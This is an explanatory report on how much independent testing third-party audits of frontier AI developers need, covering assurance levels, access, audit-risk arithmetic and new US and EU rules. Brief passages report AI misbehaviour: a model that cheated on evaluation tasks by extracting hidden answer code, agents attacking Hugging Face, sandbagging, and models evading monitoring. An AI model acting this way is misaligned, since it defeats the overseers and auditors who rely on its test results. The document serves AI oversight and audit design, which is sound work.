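# How much independent testing third-party AI audits need, and how it is allocated

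## What an outside audit of an AI developer checks

In an outside audit, an independent auditor checks whether an AI developer's models are as safe and secure as the developer (the auditee) states, and whether its practices meet the standards that apply to it. The developers covered here, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best performance of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. The paper also describes auditing as a young practice. At the end of 2025, most outside assessments of frontier models were voluntary one-off exercises under confidential contracts, and most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer does.

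Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* for measuring or characterising something, such as how many hacking exercises a model solves. *Verification* means checking whether a particular statement is true, for instance that the company ran those exercises on the model it later released. An assessment involves either or both. An *audit* is an assessment that follows a systematic process, rests on evidence and ends in assurance, a conclusion that outsiders can rely on to a stated degree. A test score alone is therefore neither an audit nor a certificate of safety. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it was renamed in February 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

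### From a test result to a safety claim

Developers begin a safety evaluation by identifying a possible harm, then measure what a model could contribute to it. AISI describes four kinds of test. In an automated question test, the model answers open-ended questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by specialists. In an agent test, the evaluator connects the model to software tools and sets it a long task. A common format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has to find a secret string of text on a target computer. In red teaming, human experts try to draw harmful help out of the model or get round its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

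Automated tests cover many subjects within days, but AISI draws no strong conclusions from them alone because they do not resemble real use. Uplift studies come closest to measuring whether the model makes a person more dangerous, but they are too slow and costly to run for every harm.

All of these tests record what the model did under particular conditions. It might have done more with better prompts, extra training or more tools. Bringing out those capabilities is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is. AISI wrote that its own elicitation was still far from the most that a determined user could achieve.

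A developer turns a test score into a safety claim by comparing it with a threshold. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, companies typically do this in two stages. They first assess whether the model has crossed a capability threshold linked to severe harm. If it has, they add safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So a company that calls a model safe may mean that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that it has the capability but safeguards keep users from accessing it. Tests on a version without safeguards measure the capability, while attempts to break the safeguards measure how well they work, and good results on one are not evidence about the other.

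### One claim through an audit

Suppose a developer states that its new model gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks, and bases this claim on 40 capture-the-flag exercises. The model solved 6, below the threshold of 20 that the company set in advance, and an internal report recommends release.

The auditor has to turn the claim into statements that evidence can support or refute. "The model" could mean the bare model or the product with its filters. "Meaningful" depends on what the model is compared with, perhaps a search engine or last year's model, and on who is using it, since help that is trivial to a professional intruder may be decisive for a beginner. "Cyberattacks" covers many skills, and AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one cyber domain to another. If all 40 exercises concern websites, the claim is much broader than the evidence for it.

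Next, the auditor can re-run the exercises to see whether the answer is still 6. The Frontier Model Forum notes that re-running tests often reveals errors in the original set-up, or shows that the model's results shift with small changes in the prompt. The auditor can also examine whether the exercises measure offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, and whether they are so hard that even a dangerous model would fail them. It can write new exercises and try harder to draw out the model's abilities. Finally, it has to establish that the tested model is the one customers receive. Even if the underlying model is unchanged, the company may have switched on a new tool or relaxed a filter since the test. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting gap "configuration drift".

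The auditor's final conclusion is narrower than the developer's claim. Brundage and colleagues offer a model conclusion for the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels: after three weeks of access through the developer's programming interface, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This covers only what the auditor found in that time and with that access, whereas the developer had claimed that the system lacked the ability. Auditors working at this level would miss skills that only sophisticated elicitation brings out, and they take much of what the company says at face value.

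### Ranking the evidence

The closest settled rules on evidence come from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, sets them out in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. In general, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than the company's own. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Collecting more evidence of the same kind, such as further memos from the same team, does not make up for poor quality.

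Applied to the illustrative cyber claim, these principles order the evidence as follows, from most to least dependent on the developer.

| Evidence | In the cyber example | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | A manager states formally that staff found no serious attack capability | The fact itself, and that nothing is missing |
| Document | The internal report, with methods and results | That the report matches what staff did |
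| Log | Machine records of every run | That the records are complete and unaltered |
| Repeated evaluation | The auditor re-runs the 40 exercises | The choice of exercises, the scoring rules, the model supplied |
| The auditor's own test | New exercises and new elicitation | The model supplied and the conditions of access |

A representation is a formal statement by the developer's staff that the auditor accepts without direct evidence. It is weak alone but can strengthen other evidence. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, the company answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers raised METR's confidence that its capability measurements were not misleading. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a statement from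 OpenAI to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An outsider cannot test such a statement without access to those results.

Documents give more detail, though the Frontier Model Forum points out that they show how a system should work and little about how it performs under stress. For information the company produces, including logs, the PCAOB requires the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls that protect them. In an AI audit, repeating the company's own procedure, which the PCAOB calls "reperformance", exposes mistakes in execution but not in design.

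The order ranks independence, which is only one part of quality. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran its own software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, relying on the long-term trend in capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's own test was more independent than this evidence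 but not robust enough to support the conclusion.

### Checking the developer's method and applying another

The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments by function. *Confirmation* assessments work within the developer's own method. The assessor may replicate tests, review whether they measure what they should, or check the whole argument from results to release decision for flaws, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. *Robustness* assessments use a different method, chosen by the assessor, and include attempts to defeat the safeguards. In *supplementation*, outside specialists provide expertise or capacity that the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for internal use.

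These functions catch different errors. A perfect replication of the 40 exercises would confirm the score of 6 even if they were the wrong exercises to use. A methodology review could identify that problem but would miss a software fault that appears only when the tests run. A fresh method can expose both problems, but it requires more time and scarcer skills, and when its result differs from the developer's, someone has to work out which method was at fault. Supplementation adds knowledge but does not independently check the claim.

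The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, with robustness work added as the model gets close. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it usually relies on the developer's own measurement of that distance. A company that underestimates how close its model is to the threshold therefore gets a lighter check.

### Risk areas

Auditors divide the possible harms into risk areas, because each calls for different tests and different experts. Brundage and colleagues propose four broad categories:

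- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons;
- unintended behaviour, from the deletion of critical files to loss of control over a system;
- information security, above all theft of the model;
- social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the facilitation of self-harm.

When checked against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, the list covered all of them except those outside frontier AI or without very significant harm.

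In practice auditors work with narrower areas. For biological misuse and cyberattack, they mostly test what the model can do. For loss of control, they also need evidence about the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* splits this area into alignment (including what the developer's internal incidents reveal about the model), control (whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them) and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. The risk of model theft depends on computer security and staff access, and hardly on the model's answers. The areas also depend on one another. A thief who copies the model can run it without the developer's filters, so a claim that filters prevent cyberattacks holds only as long as the model is secure against theft.

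### Degrees of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, auditors send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning or the answers of a version without safety training. Grey-box access gives auditors some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets them train the model further on their own data. In the cyber example, such training could bring out attack skills that prompting had missed. White-box access gives auditors all the internals, including the activations (the values the model computes as it runs) and the gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output), and lets them train the model towards any objective they choose. The borders are not quite settled, as Charnock and colleagues count the raw scores behind each next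 word as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues list them alongside black-box access at their lowest level.

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where an audit misses a dangerous ability the model has, because sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs. Developers have reason to limit access, since even word probabilities can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's design, though controlled interfaces and work on the developer's premises reduce that risk. Information about the model is separate from access to it, and ranges from yes-or-no statements about internal tests to the full reports and transcripts. An auditor may have extensive access but little information, or the reverse.

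### Why auditors cannot test everything

Time is the first limit on what an outside audit can check. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the biology evaluator SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and narrowed its work to fit, but received only four. AISI's early estimates were one to two weeks for automated tests with quality checks and a report, and several weeks for full red teaming or an uplift study. A one-week window therefore allows little more than automated tests.

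People with the right skills are scarce too. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and a specialist in network intrusion cannot judge a virology protocol. Re-running a developer's full set of tests takes a lot of computing power. Access depends on contracts whose terms the developer largely sets. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's review. METR added that no ordinary pre-release test can establish whether a model has merely learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

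Some developers have started to widen that access. Anthropic has announced a partnership for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes similar plans at OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for several embedded evaluator organisations across the priority risk areas. As access widens, the amount of material an auditor could examine grows faster than its staff.

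Every auditor has to decide how much independent testing is enough to support a conclusion, and which risk areas to focus it on. The developer knows the auditor has to make these choices, and it supplies the records, the model and the test conditions. This raises the question of how much of an audit's conclusion still holds if the developer shapes the evidence.

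## Assurance levels and legal minimums

The amount of testing an auditor needs depends on how sure the audit's readers have to be. In established auditing, the auditor and the client settle this before the work begins, usually by choosing between two levels of assurance.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

In a reasonable assurance engagement, such as the annual audit of a listed company's accounts, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, such as that the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. "Material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors work from samples and can miss well-organised fraud.

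A limited assurance engagement, often called a review, involves less work than a reasonable assurance engagement and a higher risk that the auditor misses an error. The auditor mostly questions staff and looks for figures that do not fit together. The auditor then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention that suggests a material error. This gives readers less assurance, because an auditor who checks very little may also find nothing.

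Auditing standards don't assign a percentage to either level, and the same accounts can receive either one. The levels differ in the work done to support the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power also use reasonable assurance, and that the right level depends partly on the cost of the audit and the consequences of a mistake.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

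Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for frontier AI audits. Each level sets how long the audit lasts, how much access the auditor gets, which methods the auditor uses and how independent the auditor must be. Higher levels are meant to rule out more of what they call abstraction errors, where a correct finding about one part of a company misleads readers about the whole.

Configuration drift is one such error. Another is testing the well-behaved flagship model but missing an internal model with wider permissions. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside a program that chains many tool calls. A company can also protect its public product well but leave the servers that store the model's weights exposed.

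Level 1, or limited assurance, covers one AI system and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor has black-box access to several versions of the model, sees its written reasoning and can switch off the classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The auditor runs its own private tests for dangerous capabilities, does some limited red teaming, reads the documents it receives and interviews key staff about the company's structure. It can find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, basic failures in the safeguards and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It cannot tell whether staff follow those documents or whether the company has undisclosed models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. They estimate that it costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000.

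At level 2, moderate assurance, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence rather than the company's statements, and the work takes at least several months. The auditor gets grey-box access to the company's key systems and can remove every safeguard. It receives samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, part of the training data and information about past incidents. It also sees the company's safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough) and verifies most or all parts of them.

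At level 2, the auditor starts by repeating a sample of the developer's own evaluations, then adds extensive red teaming and looks for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. It also develops a statistical signature of the model it tested to check whether customers are using the same one. It uses interviews across departments and records of past decisions to compare written policy with practice. The audit can expose negligence, basic security failures and a selective choice of favourable results. It can miss problems outside the auditor's sample, undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

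At Level 3, high assurance, the audit becomes continuing oversight. A lead auditor serves for several years and brings in specialist subcontractors. The lead auditor has white-box access to all models and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. The auditors review major training runs and releases as they happen, and automated monitoring is used to check for changes that would invalidate earlier findings. Compute accounting, which tracks what the company used its processors for, helps the auditors detect large undisclosed training runs.

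According to Brundage and colleagues, level 3 would catch most concealment. It could still fail if someone compromised the monitoring or tampered with the hardware before it reached the company, or if several parties colluded. They accept that a very sceptical reader, who expects the company to exploit every chance to deceive, would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Level 3 also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor.

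Level 4, very high assurance, uses methods from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independently selected teams monitor the company continuously, inspect its facilities without warning and use tamper-evident logs. They offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power, and they take sample hardware apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. They expect each of the two upper levels to cost several million dollars a year.

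This table uses the invented cyber claim from earlier, in which a model solved 6 of 40 exercises against a threshold of 20, to show how the conclusions change. All its wording and numbers are illustrative.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude | What it would still assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the model gives meaningful help with cyberattacks | Staff described the model truthfully, and better elicitation would not change the result |
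| 2 | We repeated 15 of the 40 exercises and the results matched. The model stayed below the threshold in our own tests without safeguards, and customers use the model we tested | The other 25 exercises are equally sound, and nobody is deceiving us |
| 3 | No model at the company, released or internal, reached the threshold, and there was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
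| 4 | The level 3 conclusion holds even if the company tried to mislead us | Nobody used an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks |

At higher assurance levels, the conclusion is broader as well as more confident. It covers one model over three weeks at level 1 and every model in the company by level 3. None of the four conclusions shows whether 20 exercises was a sensible threshold, although Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria.

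### How well the levels hold up

The levels describe what goes into an audit, and their link to what an audit catches rests on expert judgement. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of problem each level can detect but give no detection rates. Measuring those rates would take an experiment, such as planting known faults in a developer's evaluations and counting how many the auditors at each level find. Two level 1 audits with the same duration and access could differ greatly in how much they detect because one team is better at elicitation.

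Financial auditors also rely on judgement, but they have more ways to learn from their mistakes. Companies have to correct accounts that turn out to be wrong, and regulators inspect auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. Their paper has nearly fifty authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some work at evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have first-hand knowledge of the practical difficulties but also an interest in demand for this kind of work.

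Real engagements do not always fit the packages. The outside evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Astra were much shorter than the few weeks typical of level 1. An evaluator embedded in a company for one month might see records that belong to level 2 or 3 but have only a level 1 amount of time. The scheme does not show how to grade this mixture, and calling it "level 2" based on access alone would overstate what the auditor had time to check.

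A more serious limit is that auditors at levels 1 and 2 may find errors but are much less likely to find fraud. At level 2, the auditor explicitly assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. The auditor can make this assumption and still check whether a model is sandbagging through its own strategy, but checking whether the company trained the model to fail cyber tests contradicts it.

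Brundage and colleagues consider higher levels appropriate where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. But in January 2026 they described level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible. They thought that with significant investment, level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Until then, an auditor who suspects deliberate deception has no complete set of methods to use.

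They also describe their cost figures as very uncertain, and one investigation from 2026 suggests that some could be low. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated the incident. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That amount excludes staff pay, yet it already falls within the estimate for an entire level 1 audit. The comparison is loose because investigating an incident differs from testing a model before release. But the case does show that processing large amounts of evidence can be expensive even for a small team, and that an auditor may depend on the company it is auditing for the resources to do so.

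### Was level 2 ready by mid-2026?

Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become achievable in early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. They were forecasting what auditors could do, so they were not wrong merely because companies did not commission such audits. Whether the industry made those investments is a fairer test of the forecast.

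OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software called PySyft that can protect intellectual property by letting an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their material private. By January, Anthropic and AISI had tried it, but only on small systems outside production. Anthropic's and OpenAI's more recent plans for embedded evaluators could provide the access that level 2 requires without such software, although an audit requires more than access.

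There is less sign of standard methods. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 still resembled level 1 in important respects, since METR relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and lacked deep internal access. The laws and agreements that followed over the summer and in September left the standards to be set later. On this evidence, the forecast was too optimistic about standardisation, even if some of the necessary access is now coming.

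### What laws and agreements require

None of the main rules on frontier AI audits specifies how many tests an auditor must run, and most do not require the auditor to test a model at all. The table shows the rules as of early October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Outside check | Amount of independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code supporting a binding law | External model evaluations, with exceptions | No fixed number of tests; guidance on time |
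| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Annual compliance audit | None fixed; a review of compliance can suffice |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; state criteria due by 2028 | No duty to have one | Left to the auditor |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration duty from 2029 | No duty to have one | Left to the auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; effective January 2027 | No duty to have an audit | None |
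| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | External check of company controls | Left to companies and their auditors |

California has since ordered its agencies to bring forward some of the deadlines under its two laws.

### Illinois: an audit of compliance

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires some AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement has no analog in California or New York law. The state's attorney general can seek up to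 $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for later ones.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

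The company's own framework therefore determines much of what the auditor checks. If the framework promises an outside biology evaluation before every release, the auditor must check whether those evaluations happened. If it promises an evaluation only in exceptional cases, the auditor may have little testing to check. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the evaluation in either case.

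The same section of the law does give auditors one reason to test a model directly, because it prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who doubts a statement about cyberattacks may need its own evidence to tell whether it is false. But the prohibition exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor could instead check only whether staff had sound grounds for them.

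The law gives the auditor broad access to documents, covering "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Access to models is unclear because the provision does not expressly mention running tests on a model or seeing its internals. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may limit note-taking.

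An Illinois auditor might examine more governance records than an auditor working at assurance level 1 would, yet never send the model any input. A team that spent a month testing the model might have done none of the compliance work that Illinois requires. The audit provision also does not name an assurance level, so two Illinois reports could both find substantial compliance after very different amounts of work.

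Readers would have some way to tell the reports apart, because each report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The copy's usefulness will depend on the redactions, which the law allows for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

### The European code: external evaluation with exceptions

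The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than the Illinois law to requiring independent testing, though it is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. "Systemic risks" is the code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models.

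A developer can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks count as acceptable. The second is when it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

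Under either exception, a model can go without any independent testing. The comparison with a reference model is convenient for small updates, but it relies on an accurate judgement that the two models are alike in the ways that matter. The search exception reflects the shortage of specialists, and it lets a developer meet its commitment without an external test when the necessary expertise is hardest to find.

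The code's guideline of 20 business days per evaluation is the closest any of these rules comes to specifying an amount of testing. An evaluator can use it to argue against a four-day window, but it does not determine how many tests fit into the time, how strong the elicitation should be, or how likely the work is to reveal a problem.

### California and New York

California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state designates after assessing their expertise and independence. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. Applicants must set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so auditors first choose the testing,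 subject to the agency's scrutiny.

SB 813 expressly says that developers do not need an audit to operate in California, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. Developers still have an incentive to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

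AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to the legislature's digest, reproduced by CalMatters, it provides for a public registry through which people can report misconduct and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from conducting "covered" audits, which examine controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) adds that auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. The reports must give the scope, results and supporting documentation. These rules make it easier to examine an auditor's work afterwards, but they set no minimum for how much of that work must be testing.

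On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that moved some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies, and that it convened experts to recommend ways of strengthening existing law. None of this yet requires a company to commission an audit.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with laws that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the New York act shares most of its definitions and structure with the Illinois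 law, and lists the mandatory independent audit among Illinois's additions. A developer in New York can therefore meet these duties with its own evaluations.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

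According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could check some of this by reading records, but other parts would require a test, such as having an agent attempt a forbidden action to see whether the monitoring detects it. Even a thorough audit of these controls would not establish that the model is safe, because a control can operate as intended and still be too weak.

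Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

### Standards still to come

The audit rules under the EU's Digital Services Act require auditors of large online platforms to base their work on a risk assessment. The rules for frontier AI give auditors less guidance. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but standards written for company accounts do not specify how many cyber exercises to repeat or how intensively to test a model.

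This gap was already in dispute while the Illinois legislature was considering the bill. TechNet, a group representing technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions without established national standards or certifications. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms already had the necessary capabilities. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist.

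Capable evaluators can exist without a shared standard for their work, so both sides have a point. The Illinois legislature postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives the field more time to write a standard. California's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the White House accord leaves writing the standard to the companies whose controls the auditors will examine. If neither effort produces a usable standard before 2028, each Illinois auditor will have to decide for itself how much to test and explain that choice in its report.

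## How risk assessment sets the amount of testing

An auditor with no legal minimum to follow can still work out how much testing a conclusion needs. Financial auditors use the audit risk model, which students learn as a multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor accepts a claim that is materially wrong. For that to happen, the claim has to be wrong (inherent risk), the company's own checks have to miss the error (control risk), and the auditor's tests have to miss it too (detection risk). The first two depend on the company, so the auditor can only estimate them. The auditor controls detection risk through the choice, timing and number of tests. The higher inherent and control risk are, the lower detection risk has to be.

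Official standards are less exact than the formula. The PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the US standard on audit risk, calls audit risk "a function of" its parts and sets no percentages. But *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, an article from the Texas accountants' society (TSCPA), describes the risk of an error reaching the auditor as inherent risk multiplied by control risk.

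### The factors for a safety claim

Inherent risk is the chance that the invented cyber claim, based on 6 solved exercises out of 40, would be wrong if nobody at the company had checked it. Financial auditors following the PCAOB's *AS 2110* judge this kind of risk from past audits, team discussions, questions to management and comparisons that reveal inconsistent figures.

An AI auditor could use similar sources. A rise from 5 solved cyber exercises to 6 is plausible if the new model is only slightly better at programming than the previous one, but needs explaining if it is far better. Inherent risk is also higher when a claim is vague or the ability is hard to elicit. The developer's record matters too. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud, requires auditors to compare management's past accounting estimates with what happened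 later. An AI auditor could do the same with a developer's past safety claims.

Control risk is the chance that the developer's own checks fail to catch and correct an error. These checks might include having a second team re-run some of the exercises and using software to confirm that the tested model is the one about to be released. The auditor estimates control risk by testing these checks.

Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss a problem that exists. If the tests would reveal a problem 90% of the time, detection risk is 10%. Detection risk depends on the quality of the tests as well as their number. Fieldguide, an audit software company, points out that some risk remains even when an auditor tests every item, because the auditor may apply the wrong criteria.

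### A worked example

Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. The chance that an error exists and gets past the developer's controls is 80% × 50%, or 40%. Dividing 5% by 40% gives a maximum detection risk of 12.5%, so the auditor needs tests that miss no more than one error in 8.

If the auditor stops relying on the developer's checks, control risk becomes 100%. The chance that an error reaches the auditor rises to 80%, so detection risk can be no higher than 6.25%, meaning the auditor's tests can miss no more than one error in 16. The number of extra tests needed depends on what each test can reveal.

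The table adds a low-risk claim for comparison. All its figures are illustrative.

| Case | Inherent risk | Control risk | Maximum detection risk | Chance that an accepted claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor relies on the developer's checks | 80% | 50% | 12.5% | About 8% |
| Auditor does not rely on them | 80% | 100% | 6.25% | 20% |
| Low-risk claim, with reliance | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

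The last column shows how likely a claim is to be wrong given that the auditor accepted it, which is what someone reading a favourable report wants to know. The 5% audit risk is the chance, before the audit starts, that the auditor will accept a wrong claim.

In the second case, 80 out of 100 such audits would begin with a wrong claim, and the auditor would miss 5 of them. The other 20 claims would be correct, and the auditor would accept them all if the tests raised no false alarms. So 5 of the 25 accepted claims would be wrong, a 20% risk for the reader. In the first case, the developer's checks would catch and correct 40 of the 80 wrong claims, leaving 5 errors among 65 accepted claims. To bring the reader's risk down to 5%, detection risk would have to fall to about 8% in the first case and 1.3% in the second. An auditor who states a figure of 5% should therefore explain whether it is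 a share of all audits or of accepted claims.

### When an auditor can rely on the developer's checks

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors must set control risk at the maximum, which is 100% in the formula, unless they have evidence that the company's checks were well designed and worked throughout the period of reliance. Auditors may choose not to rely on the checks, perhaps because testing the claim directly is quicker.

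To test the design of a check, the auditor asks whether it would catch an error if staff carried it out properly. Suppose a second team at the developer re-runs a sample of the cyber exercises before every release. If both teams use the same grading software, the re-run will not reveal a fault in that software. An auditor can usually find such a weakness by following one evaluation from start to finish, talking to the staff and reading the documents.

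The auditor also has to find out whether the check works in practice. The second team may have skipped some releases, or its members may lack the skill or authority to do the job. The PCAOB ranks the evidence for this from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, reading records and performing the check again. Watching the team provides evidence only about that moment, according to the UK Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022). To perform the check again, the auditor might repeat the second team's work on several past releases and see whether the team missed anything.

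If the auditor's own tests find a serious error in the cyber claim, the developer's checks have probably failed. Finding no errors does not show that the checks work, because there may have been none to catch.

Evidence about checks also goes out of date. The UK standard lets auditors test an unchanged check once every three audits, but they must test checks on significant risks every time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A developer could change its evaluation process several times between annual audits, so last year's evidence will often be too old.

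For some claims, an auditor has to test the company's checks because direct tests cannot provide enough evidence. The PCAOB gives the example of information that exists only in electronic form. If a developer states that none of its internal agents caused a serious incident last year, testing the model today cannot confirm the claim. The auditor has to test how staff and software record incidents to find out whether the incident log is complete.

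### Why significant risks need direct tests

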